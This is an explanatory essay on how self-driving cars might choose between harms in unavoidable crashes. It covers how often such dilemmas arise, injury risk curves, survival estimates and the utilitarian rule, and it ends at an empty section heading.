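# When every option harms someone: utilitarian, maximin and rights-based rules for self-driving cars

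## What an unavoidable-harm dilemma is and how often one arises

A self-driving car's software uses sensors to map the people, vehicles and fixed objects around the car, predicts where the moving ones will go, and steers and brakes to avoid them. A safe path almost always exists, but occasionally there may be none. For example, pedestrians might step out from behind a parked car, too close for braking to help, when the only way around them leads into a wall. A human driver would react on the spot. Goodall (2014) observed in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that the software follows logic programmers wrote months or years earlier. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which outcome the car should aim for. Goodall knew of no earlier published research on how highly automated cars ought to crash, but philosophers and engineers have since written a good deal about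 it.

An unavoidable-harm dilemma is a situation in which every manoeuvre the car can physically make puts at least one person at serious risk. Serious risk need not mean certain death. The car's speed, grip and available room at that moment determine which manoeuvres are possible.

Ordinary driving also puts people at risk, but a safe option remains. Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019) gives the example of a car approaching a crossing where a pedestrian may or may not step out. The software must determine how hard to brake, and it can slow the car early with little downside for anyone. In a dilemma, no such option exists. Philosophers also study a simplified version called a trolley case, named after Philippa Foot's puzzle about a runaway trolley whose driver can stay on course and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one.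 Keeling defines a trolley case for cars as a choice between exactly two actions with known outcomes, neither of which satisfies the interests of everyone affected. In a real dilemma, the car may have dozens of possible paths, and the outcomes of each may be known only as probabilities.

### Inevitable collisions and danger cones

In 2004, Thierry Fraichard and Asama described a robot as being in an "inevitable collision state" if it will eventually hit an obstacle whatever path it takes from there. A car travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres an hour, needs 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 metres to stop if its brakes can slow it by 7 metres per second every second. On a street too narrow to steer around an obstacle, the car can stop for one 20 metres ahead, but one 10 metres ahead puts it in an inevitable collision state.

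Software that checks every planned path against this test can keep the car from driving itself into such a state, but other road users can still put it there, for example by stepping out 10 metres ahead. Goodall notes that the robotics researchers concede that even perfect sensing cannot guarantee safety among human drivers, pedestrians and wildlife. They instead offer a probability model of how others usually behave, which keeps the car out of moderate and high risk as long as others behave that way.

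A collision can be inevitable without posing a dilemma, since the obstacle may be a rubbish bin. Inevitability is also too strict a test, because it requires certainty. In *Ethics for Robots* (2019), the philosopher Derek Leben proposes a looser test based on how a car predicts movement. The car's forecast of another vehicle's position is good for the next instant and worse for each moment after, so the possible positions spread out in a cone, like the forecast track of a hurricane. Fast vehicles have wider cones than pedestrians. Somewhere between normal driving and an inevitable collision, two predicted paths come so close that a reasonable driver would shout in alarm. Leben calls this range the "danger cone", and he defines a dilemma as a situation in which every possible action takes the car into the danger cone of another object.

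One of Goodall's examples shows the difference between the tests. A car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can leave the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past on the right. This works if the bus returns to its own lane, but a severe offset collision is more likely. Because squeezing past might succeed, the car is not in an inevitable collision state, but it is in a dilemma by Leben's test, and any sensible account of the problem should include this case.

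Leben leaves the threshold of the danger cone open and says its exact value does not matter for his purposes. But the value affects how common dilemmas are, since they are fairly common under a cautious threshold and very rare under a strict one. His wording also covers "objects" of any kind, so it needs the condition that a person is at serious risk, which a wall meets only because someone is in the car.

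### The base case

Leben compares three kinds of rule for these situations. Two of them use survival probabilities, which are the estimated chances, from 0 to 1, that each person lives if the car takes a given manoeuvre. The utilitarian rule selects the manoeuvre with the highest sum of survival probabilities. The maximin rule selects the manoeuvre whose worst-off person has the highest survival probability. A rights-based rule forbids manoeuvres that violate someone's rights without consent, even if they have the highest sum of survival probabilities.

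A single example makes the rules easier to compare. It comes from Leben's 2017 paper "A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles", and the numbers here follow the summary in Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017). A car with one passenger is driving down a city street when four pedestrians stumble out from behind a parked car. If it brakes in its lane it will still hit them. If it swerves it will hit a solid wall. A payoff table has one row for each manoeuvre and one column for each person:

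| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Pedestrian 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Swerve into wall | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The 0.99 stands for a person the car leaves unharmed. All the figures are assumed for this example, and whether a car could estimate them on the road is a separate problem. The table leaves out who caused the danger and how old anyone is. It also has only two rows, while a real car can brake and steer at once, which Goodall says often works better at highway speed than braking alone.

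### The objection that it never happens

Many engineers regard these dilemmas as a distraction. In 2016 the *Guardian* asked Google's self-driving car team about trolley-style dilemmas, and its principal engineer, Andrew Chatham, replied that the cars had never met one "in all our journeys". The same year Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver-assistance and active safety systems at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* that 99 per cent of the engineering work went into preventing these situations. Leben recounts both exchanges and reports that engineers give him this answer more often than any other.

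Although von Hugo played down the dilemma, he also answered it. If the car can be sure of saving only one person, he said, "Save the one in the car." David McCarthy, a Mercedes spokesman in Australia, agreed that the vehicle's design protects the people inside it. Days later the *Daily Mail* ran a headline announcing that Mercedes cars would run over a child rather than risk injuring a passenger. Leben calls the headline an overreaction, and adds that the opposite answer would have produced a headline about cars programmed to kill their owners, which is probably why most manufacturers avoid the subject. Still, von Hugo did give a rule for crashes, and his reason was that the car should attempt the rescue most likely to succeed.

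Some people still deny that such dilemmas arise. In August 2026 David Twohig, who has worked for the driverless-taxi company Waymo, called the trolley problem a myth in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). According to the French motoring site, he holds that a self-driving car could not, in theory, end up unable to prevent an accident. The site questioned this claim, commenting "Vraiment?" ("Really?").

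The claim is hard to defend in that strong form. Goodall describes a car waiting at a red light, boxed in by other traffic, as a distracted truck driver comes up from behind. No software can prevent that collision. Keeling reports a more careful version of the claim from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who argues that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to face a dilemma, while a car moving fast enough to face one is unlikely to have the control it needs to choose who is harmed. This argument probably rules out many of the scenarios in the literature, but it works less well when a car loses one kind of control and keeps another. Leben describes a 2008 crash in Clearwater, Florida, in which a car slid on standing water into a bus shelter and killed a 72-year-old man. He suggests that a computer might also have had no brakes but some steering, and with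 enough time could have turned away from the shelter at some extra risk to a driver who had a seatbelt and airbags.

Chatham's experience in 2016 was almost no evidence about how rare dilemmas are, because Google's cars had driven only 1.4 million miles by then. American drivers covered about 3 trillion miles in 2014 and had around 30,000 fatal crashes, or one per 100 million miles. If dilemmas arose at that rate, a fleet would have a nearly 99 per cent chance of driving 1.4 million miles without meeting one. But Americans drive so much that, by Leben's calculation, even cars ten times safer would have about 3,000 fatal crashes a year in the United States.

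Leben's figure of 3,000 a year counts fatal crashes, most of which need not involve any choice between people. The country would have 300 dilemmas a year if one in ten of those crashes were a dilemma, but only three if one in a thousand were. Leben admits that data on the frequency of dilemmas are hard to come by, and his calculation does not estimate it. It does show that a rate too low to detect in any test fleet could still mean a steady number of deaths.

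### The driving record to 2026

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 per cent fewer. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rate was 0.01 per million miles for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

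Waymo produces these comparisons itself, using police reports for the human figures. It raises the human figure for injury crashes because an estimated 32 per cent of them are never reported to the police, and it weights the human rates towards the districts where its cars drive most. The comparisons exclude freeways, where speeds are highest. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own estimate in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, in four of the five areas, and found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers. The two percentages differ because they measure different things, but both show the cars crashing much less often than human drivers.

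Waymo's rates imply roughly 180 injury crashes, about three of them serious, regardless of fault. That gives few crashes to search for dilemmas, and they come from a tiny sample of driving. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, cites federal figures of 39,254 road deaths in the United States in 2024, at 1.19 per 100 million miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles. At that rate, Americans drive as many miles as Waymo's entire record in about 45 minutes.

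Public crash reports from 2025 and 2026 so far contain no clear case in which a driverless car had a real choice between victims. The closest match to the base case happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo hit a nine-year-old crossing the road in a school zone. Waymo told NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, that the child came out from behind an SUV and that the car braked hard. It slowed from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, by the company's figures in Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026), and the child had minor injuries. As in the base case, a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstacle and the car had no room to stop. But the car was unoccupied, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal crash investigator,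 so there was no passenger to weigh against the child. Vehicles had stopped in the opposing lane, so a swerve to the left might have endangered others.

Other crashes look more like Goodall's car at the red light. In Los Angeles in September 2026, a speeding SUV crossed three lanes and hit a slowing Waymo head-on, according to the federal filing in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In Atlanta the next month, a car that had just struck another vehicle ran into a Waymo stopped in its lane, according to a second filing on The Machine Record. A death in Dallas in August had even less to do with the software's choices. Another car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the headline of CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). It is hard to see what the Waymo could have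 done to prevent the Los Angeles or Atlanta crash, so both count against Twohig's claim as Caradisiac reports it, but neither shows a car choosing whom to hit.

In Scottsdale, Arizona, in February 2026, a Waymo slowed and steered right to avoid a car that another collision had pushed into its lane, according to a report to NHTSA. The software chose one path over others, though there is no sign that the alternatives would have hurt different people. Filings like those from Los Angeles and Atlanta describe how the vehicles moved and what they struck, but not the paths the software rejected or the risks it assigned to them, so a dilemma could go unnoticed. If dilemmas arose once per 100 million miles, Waymo would have met two or three by now. The lack of a known case is therefore stronger evidence that dilemmas are rare than it was in 2016, but it is not conclusive.

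### Why rarity does not remove the question

Keeling argues that the dispute over frequency matters less than it seems. He grants, for the sake of argument, that no car will ever face a trolley case, but he rejects the premise that a type of case matters to design only if cars will actually encounter it. No real gas is ideal, yet the ideal gas law describes well enough how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another in real gases. Similarly, an imagined crash can isolate one morally relevant feature and show whether it makes a difference.

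In Keeling's own example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will slide into the pedestrians and kill them, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, who will die while the crowd goes unharmed. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake. If so, the rule cannot simply be "minimise harm", because there is a morally relevant difference between causing a death and allowing one. Someone who thinks the car should accelerate will reject this conclusion, but the example is still useful because it reveals a disagreement about design that a record of safe miles would not.

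The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids object that trolley cases involve known outcomes, and that reasoning about these differs in kind from reasoning about risks. Keeling replies that a car unsure what will happen must weigh each possible outcome by its likelihood, which trolley cases don't help with, but that it also needs a measure of how bad each outcome would be, whether that outcome is certain or merely possible.

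Leben makes a simpler point that doesn't depend on how often these dilemmas arise. Collision-avoidance software always ranks some possible collisions as worse than others, even if they never happen. A system that treats every obstacle as equally bad to hit assumes that hitting a person is no worse than hitting a bin. The ranking also affects ordinary driving, such as how the car angles itself as it slows near a hazard. Each adjustment is slight, but a fleet makes millions of them.

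## Estimating each person's chance of survival

To rank the possible crashes, the software needs an estimate of each person's chance of survival on each path the car could take. A real car would have to produce these estimates in a fraction of a second. It would detect and classify the objects around it, estimate how many people are in each vehicle, and predict the speed and angle of each possible collision. It would then convert these into a risk of injury and multiply that by the chance that the collision happens. An error at any step would carry through to the payoff table.

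### Leben's harm value

Leben calls the estimated risk of severe harm to one person on one path an "h-value", or harm value. It runs from 0 to 1 and depends on relative velocity, relative angle, protection, and the person's size and age. Relative velocity is the speed at which two objects approach each other, so two vehicles driving head-on towards each other at 30 and 20 miles per hour have a relative velocity of 50. Relative angle is 0 when an object is coming straight at the person. Protection depends on whether the person is on foot, on a bicycle or inside a vehicle.

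The car will often be unable to determine someone's size or age. Leben would then use a default value based on the average, as he would for the number of people in a vehicle. Each person gets a separate harm value, so if a car with one passenger hits a wall, that path has one value, and if it hits a vehicle with three people inside, the path has four. A path with no collision has a harm value of 0.

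Leben puts all injuries on a single scale with death at the far end. He uses the probability of death as a stand-in for damage to health in general, partly because large databases already record fatal crashes along with their speeds and angles. On this reading, the survival probability is one minus the harm value, so a harm value of 0.08 means a survival probability of 0.92. Leben is willing to put the most painful and disabling survivable injury at the end of the scale instead. That change could reverse the ranking of two manoeuvres if one carries a small risk of death and the other a large risk of paralysis.

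He also writes that the method involves no moral assumptions up to this point. This is doubtful, because somebody has to decide which injuries count and what the car should assume about a stranger, and neither decision is purely technical.

### From sensor readings to an impact speed

The car's software groups readings from its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into objects and labels each one. The label determines how much protection the software assumes a person has, so a wrong label can distort the survival estimate more than a small error in speed. If the software mistook a cyclist for a car, it would assume the rider had a steel shell and an airbag. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, warn that software that learns from data can also come to penalise characteristics such as a pedestrian's age, gender or physical health,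 and so systematically expose some groups to more risk than others. This could happen even if the harm formula treated everyone alike. For example, if the car detected one group of pedestrians slightly later than another, it would brake later for them and hit them at a higher speed.

Occupancy is harder to estimate, because a car may be unable to see into other vehicles. If the default is two people and a van holds six, the payoff table lacks columns for four of them, and any sum of survival probabilities leaves them out. The maximin rule depends less on how many people are involved, but an unseen passenger, such as an infant in the back seat, might be the worst-off person.

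An average occupancy of, say, 1.5 people doesn't fit a table with one column per person. A designer could give each seat a column and multiply an occupant's risk of death by the chance that the seat is occupied. If the chance of occupancy is 0.2 and an occupant's risk of death is 0.9, the result is 0.18. The seat then looks fairly safe, although anyone sitting in it would probably die.

The next step is to predict the car's speed at impact. If the car brakes steadily, this is √(u² − 2ad), where u is its starting speed, a its deceleration and d the distance to the obstacle. The car described earlier is travelling at 14 metres per second with a pedestrian 10 metres ahead. If its brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second, it hits the pedestrian at √(196 − 140) = 7.5 metres per second, or 27 kilometres an hour. If the road is wetter than the software estimates and the brakes slow the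 car by only 5 metres per second every second, it hits at 35 kilometres an hour.

Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, analysed a choice much like the base case. A car with two occupants can stay on course and hit a rigid barrier, or steer into two pedestrians. It starts 10 metres away at 20 metres per second and brakes at up to 5 metres per second squared. In their simulation, it hits at 17.32 metres per second, or about 62 kilometres an hour. They estimate the pedestrians' injuries from the impact speed. For the occupants, they calculate how far the front of the car will crumple, and treat anything beyond 0.59 metres as high risk because the damage then reaches the passenger cell.

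The number of people in a car affects how far it crumples, as well as how many could be hurt. Pickering and Burnham model the front of the car as a spring, and two 80-kilogram occupants add about 13 per cent to the car's mass, so it crumples about 6 per cent further at the same speed. Crumple depth and impact speed are different quantities, so the model converts both to a common scale using fuzzy logic, which grades things by degree. The decision therefore depends on both the predicted injuries and how the designers drew that scale.

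In collisions between vehicles, injury depends on how abruptly each person's own vehicle changes speed, so relative velocity isn't enough to estimate the risk. If a 1,500-kilogram car and a 3,000-kilogram van meet head-on at a closing speed of 60 kilometres an hour and lock together, the car's speed changes by 40 kilometres an hour and the van's by only 20. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a separate injury model for each vehicle, based on that vehicle's change in speed, then combines the results into the chance of at least one injury. Risks of 0.2 and 0.1, for example, combine to 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28. The combined figure suits a safety target for a fleet, but a payoff table has to list the two risks separately because the rules combine them differently.

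The angle of impact matters because a glancing blow transfers less momentum than a direct one. To account for this, Waymo researchers Campolettano, Scanlon and Victor divide the speed of a side contact by 1.5 in *Representative Pedestrian Collision Injury Risk Distributions for a Dense-Urban US ODD*, so a 15 mile-per-hour sideswipe counts as a 10 mile-per-hour frontal impact.

### Injury risk functions

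An injury risk function converts an impact speed, and sometimes other facts, into a probability of injury. Researchers collect crashes for which they know both the speed and the outcome, and then fit a curve to them. Most use logistic regression, which for a single input has this form:

P(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bv)))

Here P is the probability of the injury, v is the impact speed in kilometres an hour, and e is about 2.718. The values of a and b are those that best fit the crash data. P is always between 0 and 1, and its curve is S-shaped. It is nearly flat at low speeds, steep in the middle and nearly flat again as P approaches 1. A larger b makes the middle steeper.

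Rosén and Sander, in *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*, give a = −6.9 and b = 0.090 for the risk of death. They had fitted this curve to 490 German crashes from 1999 to 2007 in which the front of a car hit a pedestrian aged 15 or over, 36 of whom died. The risk at two speeds is:

- At 30 km/h, a + bv = −6.9 + 2.7 = −4.2, so P = 1 / (1 + e^4.2) = 0.015.
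- At 50 km/h, a + bv = −6.9 + 4.5 = −2.4, so P = 1 / (1 + e^2.4) = 0.083.

The survival probability falls from 0.985 to 0.917, so the risk of death rises more than fivefold. For the car with a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, the risk is about 1.1 per cent on the dry road and 2.4 per cent on the wet one, so a mistake about tyre grip can double a harm value.

On this curve, a pedestrian's survival probability falls to 0.05 only at an impact speed of about 109 kilometres an hour, which is very unlikely on a city street after braking. The base case's figures are therefore much more extreme than a real urban crash would usually produce. At city speeds, most pedestrians' survival probabilities would be above 0.9, and two manoeuvres might differ by only a few hundredths, so the accuracy of the estimates matters more.

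Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted newer curves to 202 American crashes, nearly all of them from 2015 to 2022. The two IIHS researchers included the height of the vehicle's front end and the pedestrian's sex and age as well as speed. With the other inputs at their averages, their formula for death is:

P(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(3.280 − 0.123(v − 42.79)))

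This gives a risk of 0.8 per cent at 30 kilometres an hour and 8.4 per cent at 50. The risk of a serious or fatal injury also depends on the height of the vehicle's front end. At 56 kilometres an hour, it is 52 per cent with a front end as high as the median car's and 90 per cent with one as high as the median pickup truck's. Leben's five inputs include the size of the person, and he adds that the size of the vehicle is relevant, but this result suggests that front-end height should be a separate input.

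In Monfort and Mueller's formula, the risk of death also rises with age. For someone hit at 50 kilometres an hour, it is about 4 per cent at age 20 and about 22 per cent at age 80. In their small sample, the effect of age was statistically significant for less severe injuries but not for deaths. A car that assumed everyone was about 40 would ignore the difference in risk, but the law may not allow it to use a person's age at all.

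### The functions used to assess driverless cars

Waymo's researchers use injury risk functions to judge how dangerous a collision was, or would have been in a simulation. Campolettano and colleagues took existing German curves and averaged them over the ages of American pedestrians, so that speed is the only input. The risk of death is 1 / (1 + e^(7.000 − 0.087v)), where v is the impact speed. They applied the curves to 42 collisions between human-driven vehicles and pedestrians, which dashboard cameras had recorded over about 66 million miles of driving in Los Angeles. The impact speeds ranged from about 1.6 to 65 kilometres an hour, and the risk of serious injury ranged from under 2 per cent to about 55 per cent.

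Risk curves from different countries can differ considerably. *Logistic regression analysis of pedestrian casualty risk in passenger vehicle collisions*, which uses 104 Chinese crashes, puts the risk of death at 26 per cent at 50 kilometres an hour and 50 per cent at 58. Those two points imply a risk of about 2.5 per cent at 30.

| Curve | Crash data | Risk of death at 30 km/h | Risk of death at 50 km/h |
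|---|---|---|---|
| Rosén and Sander | Germany, 490 crashes | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| Campolettano and colleagues | Germany, adjusted to US ages | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Monfort and Mueller | United States, 202 crashes | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| *Logistic regression analysis of pedestrian casualty risk in passenger vehicle collisions* | China, 104 crashes | 2.5% | 26% |

The German and American curves are close on deaths but not on serious injuries. At 50 kilometres an hour, the curve that Campolettano and colleagues use gives a 35 per cent risk of serious injury, while Monfort and Mueller's gives 55 per cent. Monfort and Mueller attribute most of the difference between the two countries to America's larger vehicles. When they set the front-end height to that of a typical car, their curve came close to the German one.

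Schubert, Babisch and colleagues published a more recent set of Waymo functions, based on many more crashes, in *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*. They used German records from 1999 to 2021 covering 3,112 pedestrians in collisions with passenger vehicles, including 2,524 frontal strikes. The functions take into account collision speed, the pedestrian's age, sex and height relative to the bumper, and whether the vehicle was speeding up or slowing down before impact. The researchers fitted separate functions for trucks and buses, though from only 87 frontal strikes. Heavy vehicles were more likely than passenger vehicles to cause serious injury at low speeds.

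Schubert and colleagues also included children and found that they had a higher risk of injury than young adults. Rosén and Sander's curve excludes pedestrians under 15 and Monfort and Mueller's excludes those under 16, so neither covers the nine-year-old the Waymo hit in Santa Monica. A planner using either curve would have to treat a child as an adult, even though a child running out from behind a parked vehicle is one of the most familiar examples in the debate.

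*An omni-directional model of injury risk in planar crashes*, by McMurry, Cormier and colleagues, presents a single model of injury risk for people inside vehicles. It covers impacts from any direction, excluding rollovers, whereas earlier models typically covered one direction, such as frontal crashes. The model is based on American crash records from 2001 to 2015 and 2017 to 2019, limited to adults in fairly new passenger vehicles. The paper also discusses how to handle facts that may be unavailable to a car at the time of the crash, a problem Leben addresses with default values.

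The two Waymo models could, in principle, provide the injury risks for both sides of a payoff table. Both cover two thresholds on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard measure of injury severity: level 3 and above (serious) and level 5 and above. Neither predicts death, so a planner that used both would be comparing risks of serious injury rather than survival probabilities. The researchers built these models to evaluate driving systems, and using them on the road to choose between people would be much more demanding.

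### The chance that the collision happens

A harm value describes what happens if the car hits someone, but many collisions in a dilemma are not certain to happen. Leben illustrates the difference by asking whether you would rather face a high chance of being hit by a paper plane or a medium chance of being hit by a real one. The software therefore multiplies the probability of a collision by the risk of death in that collision. If a pedestrian has a 60 per cent chance of being hit and an 8 per cent risk of dying if hit, the overall risk of death is 4.8 per cent and the chance of survival is 95.2 per cent.

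The calculation is more complicated when the impact speed is uncertain too. Suppose a pedestrian has a 40 per cent chance of getting clear, a 30 per cent chance of being hit at 30 kilometres an hour and a 30 per cent chance of being hit at 50. With Rosén and Sander's curve, the overall risk of death is (0.3 × 0.015) + (0.3 × 0.083), or about 2.9 per cent. A planner that used only the average impact speed of 40 would get 2.1 per cent. This is too low because the curve steepens at these speeds, so an impact at 50 adds more risk, compared with one at 40, than an impact at 30 removes.

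*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives the full version of this calculation. The other object's position, direction and speed each have a range of possible values with different probabilities. For every combination that would produce a collision, the method calculates the collision's severity and weights it by the combination's probability, then adds up the results with an integral. The accuracy of the result depends on the predicted probabilities. Many dilemmas begin when someone does something unexpected, and the predictions are probably least reliable in those cases.

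### How large the errors are

Injury risk functions are estimated from crash records, which are incomplete. Many collisions with pedestrians and cyclists never reach the police or an insurer, as Waymo (2024) notes, and even the major databases lack detail about them. The missing cases are mostly mild, so collisions look more dangerous than they are. Suppose cars hit 100 pedestrians at 50 kilometres an hour and 8 die. If a database contains all 8 deaths but only half of the 92 survivors, the risk of death appears to be 8 in 54, or 15 per cent, instead of 8 per cent.

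This bias once produced very large errors. Rosén and Sander report that earlier studies put the risk of death at 50 kilometres an hour between 40 and 90 per cent, compared with roughly 10 per cent in more recent work. Researchers now correct for the bias by weighting each crash. Monfort and Mueller compared the mix of injuries in their sample with national estimates, and gave mild cases more weight and severe ones less. *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* (2018) makes a similar correction to French data for mild injuries that the police never recorded. But these corrections depend on estimating how many cases are missing. If pedestrian crashes are recorded less completely than crashes between vehicles, a car that used both sets of records without enough correction would overstate the danger to pedestrians relative to the danger to its own passengers.

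The recorded speeds are also estimates, which investigators often work out from skid marks and an estimate of how hard the car braked. Rosén and Sander judge that the German figures have a typical random error of up to about 15 per cent. They added more random error to the data, watched how a and b changed, and then worked backwards to estimate the curve without error. They concluded that their curve is reliable up to 50 kilometres an hour, but that random errors flatten it and probably make it understate the risk at higher speeds.

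Even if the speeds were measured perfectly, a sample of a few hundred crashes would leave a wide margin of error. Monfort and Mueller estimate that each extra kilometre an hour multiplies the odds of death by 1.13, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.20. If only this number varies within its interval, the risk of death runs from about 7 to 12 per cent at 50 kilometres an hour and from 14 to 46 per cent at 60. In the base case, the worst-off person's survival probability differs by only four percentage points between braking and swerving, and an error of that size is enough to reverse the maximin rule's choice.

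Estimates for the people inside the car are no more certain. Crashes into trees are a reasonable guide to crashes into walls or posts. *Factors related to severe single-vehicle tree crashes* estimates that hitting a tree 20 kilometres an hour faster multiplies the odds of a fatal rather than a slight injury by about 5, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 12.

The predicted probabilities also need to be calibrated, meaning that they match what actually happens. Of all the people to whom the software gives a survival probability of 0.9, about nine in ten should survive. Developers need many crashes to test this, and Waymo's record to June 2026 implies about three with a serious injury or a death. They therefore have to rely on crashes involving human drivers, who may brake and steer differently from the software. Poor calibration matters less if the software overstates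 everyone's risk by the same proportion, because the option with the lowest total risk stays the same. If it overstates the risk only for pedestrians, the car will swerve too often.

To avoid false precision, a designer could have the software treat two options as equal whenever the gap between them is smaller than the likely error. But since the errors are large and the gaps at city speeds are often small, the tie-breaker might end up deciding most dilemmas.

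### Weighting survival by healthy life-years

A given chance of survival counts the same for a 5-year-old as for a 90-year-old. Some people think the car should give more weight to the person with more life ahead. Leben discusses doing this with quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, a measure that health services use to allocate scarce treatment. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poor health as less.

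In Leben's example, person A has a survival probability of 0.5 and 30 QALYs remaining, and person B has a survival probability of 0.8 and 5 QALYs remaining. B is more likely to survive, but A has more expected QALYs (0.5 × 30 = 15, against 0.8 × 5 = 4 for B). Leben finds it plausible that a self-interested person who didn't know whether they would be A or B would want the car to favour the one with more healthy years left.

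He is nevertheless wary of the idea because QALYs already attract many moral objections in medicine. He expects public outrage if everyone on the street had a health score that a car could use to weigh their life against someone else's. He also thinks the proposal comes dangerously close to ranking people by social value, which his theory forbids. He concludes that the weighting is defensible in principle but politically riskier than using survival probabilities alone.

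There is also a practical obstacle, because the car would need everyone's score before it decides. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that people might have to carry devices that broadcast their scores. That would amount to mass surveillance of medical information to handle a very rare event.

The disability-rights organisation DREDF warns in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs* that collision software may disproportionately harm disabled people if it uses individual health information or estimates a person's likelihood of survival. The concern about survival estimates applies to Leben's basic method as well as the weighted version. Its seriousness depends on the rule, since a low survival probability can count against a person under one rule and in their favour under another. QALYs would separately disadvantage disabled people by counting a year lived with a disability as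 worth less than a year without one.

The weights can also have the opposite of their intended effect. Suppose the car must hit either A or B, and the person it hits has a survival probability of 0.1 while the other has 0.99. Without weights, the two options are tied. With them, hitting A gives values of 3 for A and 4.95 for B, and hitting B gives 29.7 for A and 0.5 for B. The sums favour hitting B, which saves the person with more healthy years left, as intended. But Leben proposes the weights as a possible addition to a maximin procedure, which compares the lowest values, 3 and 0.5. The car would then hit A and protect the person with fewer healthy years to lose.

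## The utilitarian rule, which maximises expected survivors

Once the software has a payoff table, it can rank the manoeuvres by adding up each row. If sᵢ(a) is person i's survival probability when the car takes manoeuvre a, and n people are at risk, the utilitarian rule chooses the manoeuvre with the highest value of:

U(a) = s₁(a) + s₂(a) + … + sₙ(a)

This total is the expected number of survivors, meaning the average number who would live if the same situation happened many times. Subtracting it from n gives the expected number of deaths, so maximising survivors and minimising deaths are the same thing. The software has three steps:

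1. Add up the survival probabilities in each row.
2. Choose the manoeuvre with the highest total.
3. If two manoeuvres tie for the highest total, choose either.

In the base case, the expected number of survivors is 0.99 + (4 × 0.05) = 1.19 if the car brakes and 0.01 + (4 × 0.99) = 3.97 if it swerves. With five people at risk, that means 3.81 expected deaths if it brakes and 1.03 if it swerves. The car therefore swerves into the wall, almost certainly killing its passenger.

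Swapping the 0.05 and the 0.01 makes the pedestrians slightly more likely to die in a collision than the passenger. Braking then gives 1.03 expected survivors and swerving gives 4.01, so the car still swerves. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that the same swap reverses the maximin rule's choice.

In Leben's version of the utilitarian rule, the car adds up the harm values for each path and takes the path with the lowest sum. If a path hits a cyclist, with a harm value of 0.1 for the car's passenger and 0.8 for the cyclist, its sum is 0.9. This version agrees with maximising expected survivors only if every row of the payoff table covers the same people. If a table included the three people in a van only on the path that hits the van, their survival probabilities would raise only that path's total, and hitting the van could score higher than missing it. Harm values avoid this problem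 because a person whom the car misses adds nothing to the sum.

The rule also gives no weight to whether deaths happen together. The certain death of one person and a one-in-four chance that four people die at once both count as one expected death.

### An earlier utilitarian program

Programmers had turned utilitarianism into software before the debate about crashes began. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe a program called JEREMY. It follows the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the most pleasure, minus displeasure, for everyone affected. In Leben's account of the algorithm, it multiplies the intensity, duration and likelihood of each person's pleasure or pain, then adds up the results:

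Net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × likelihood)

Leben calculates the expected losses for someone who could save a drowning nine-year-old by ruining a new pair of shoes. He puts the loss of the shoes at 260 points, with a point worth roughly a dollar. For the child's death, he uses the $50,000 per year of life that insurers apply to dialysis, over 72 remaining years, and adds a $500,000 death benefit, which makes 4.1 million points. Even if the child has only a 1 per cent chance of drowning without help, the expected loss is 41,000 points, far more than the loss of the shoes.

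JEREMY itself leaves out duration. The user rates each person's pleasure or displeasure from 2 to −2 and chooses a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. If death counts as −2 and every death in the base case is "very likely" (0.8), braking scores 4 × (−2 × 0.8) = −6.4 and swerving scores −1.6, so JEREMY also favours swerving. But a death can't be rated below −2, so three people who are very likely to be "somewhat" displeased score −2.4 in total, which is worse than one very likely death. Including duration would correct much of this, since a death takes away decades of life and a minor annoyance may last only minutes.

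Anderson and colleagues concluded that utilitarianism is consistent and complete but conflicts with most ethicists' intuitions, because it can permit killing one person to save five. They moved on to software that balances several duties, because they considered the duty not to harm stronger than the duty to help.

### What the sum includes

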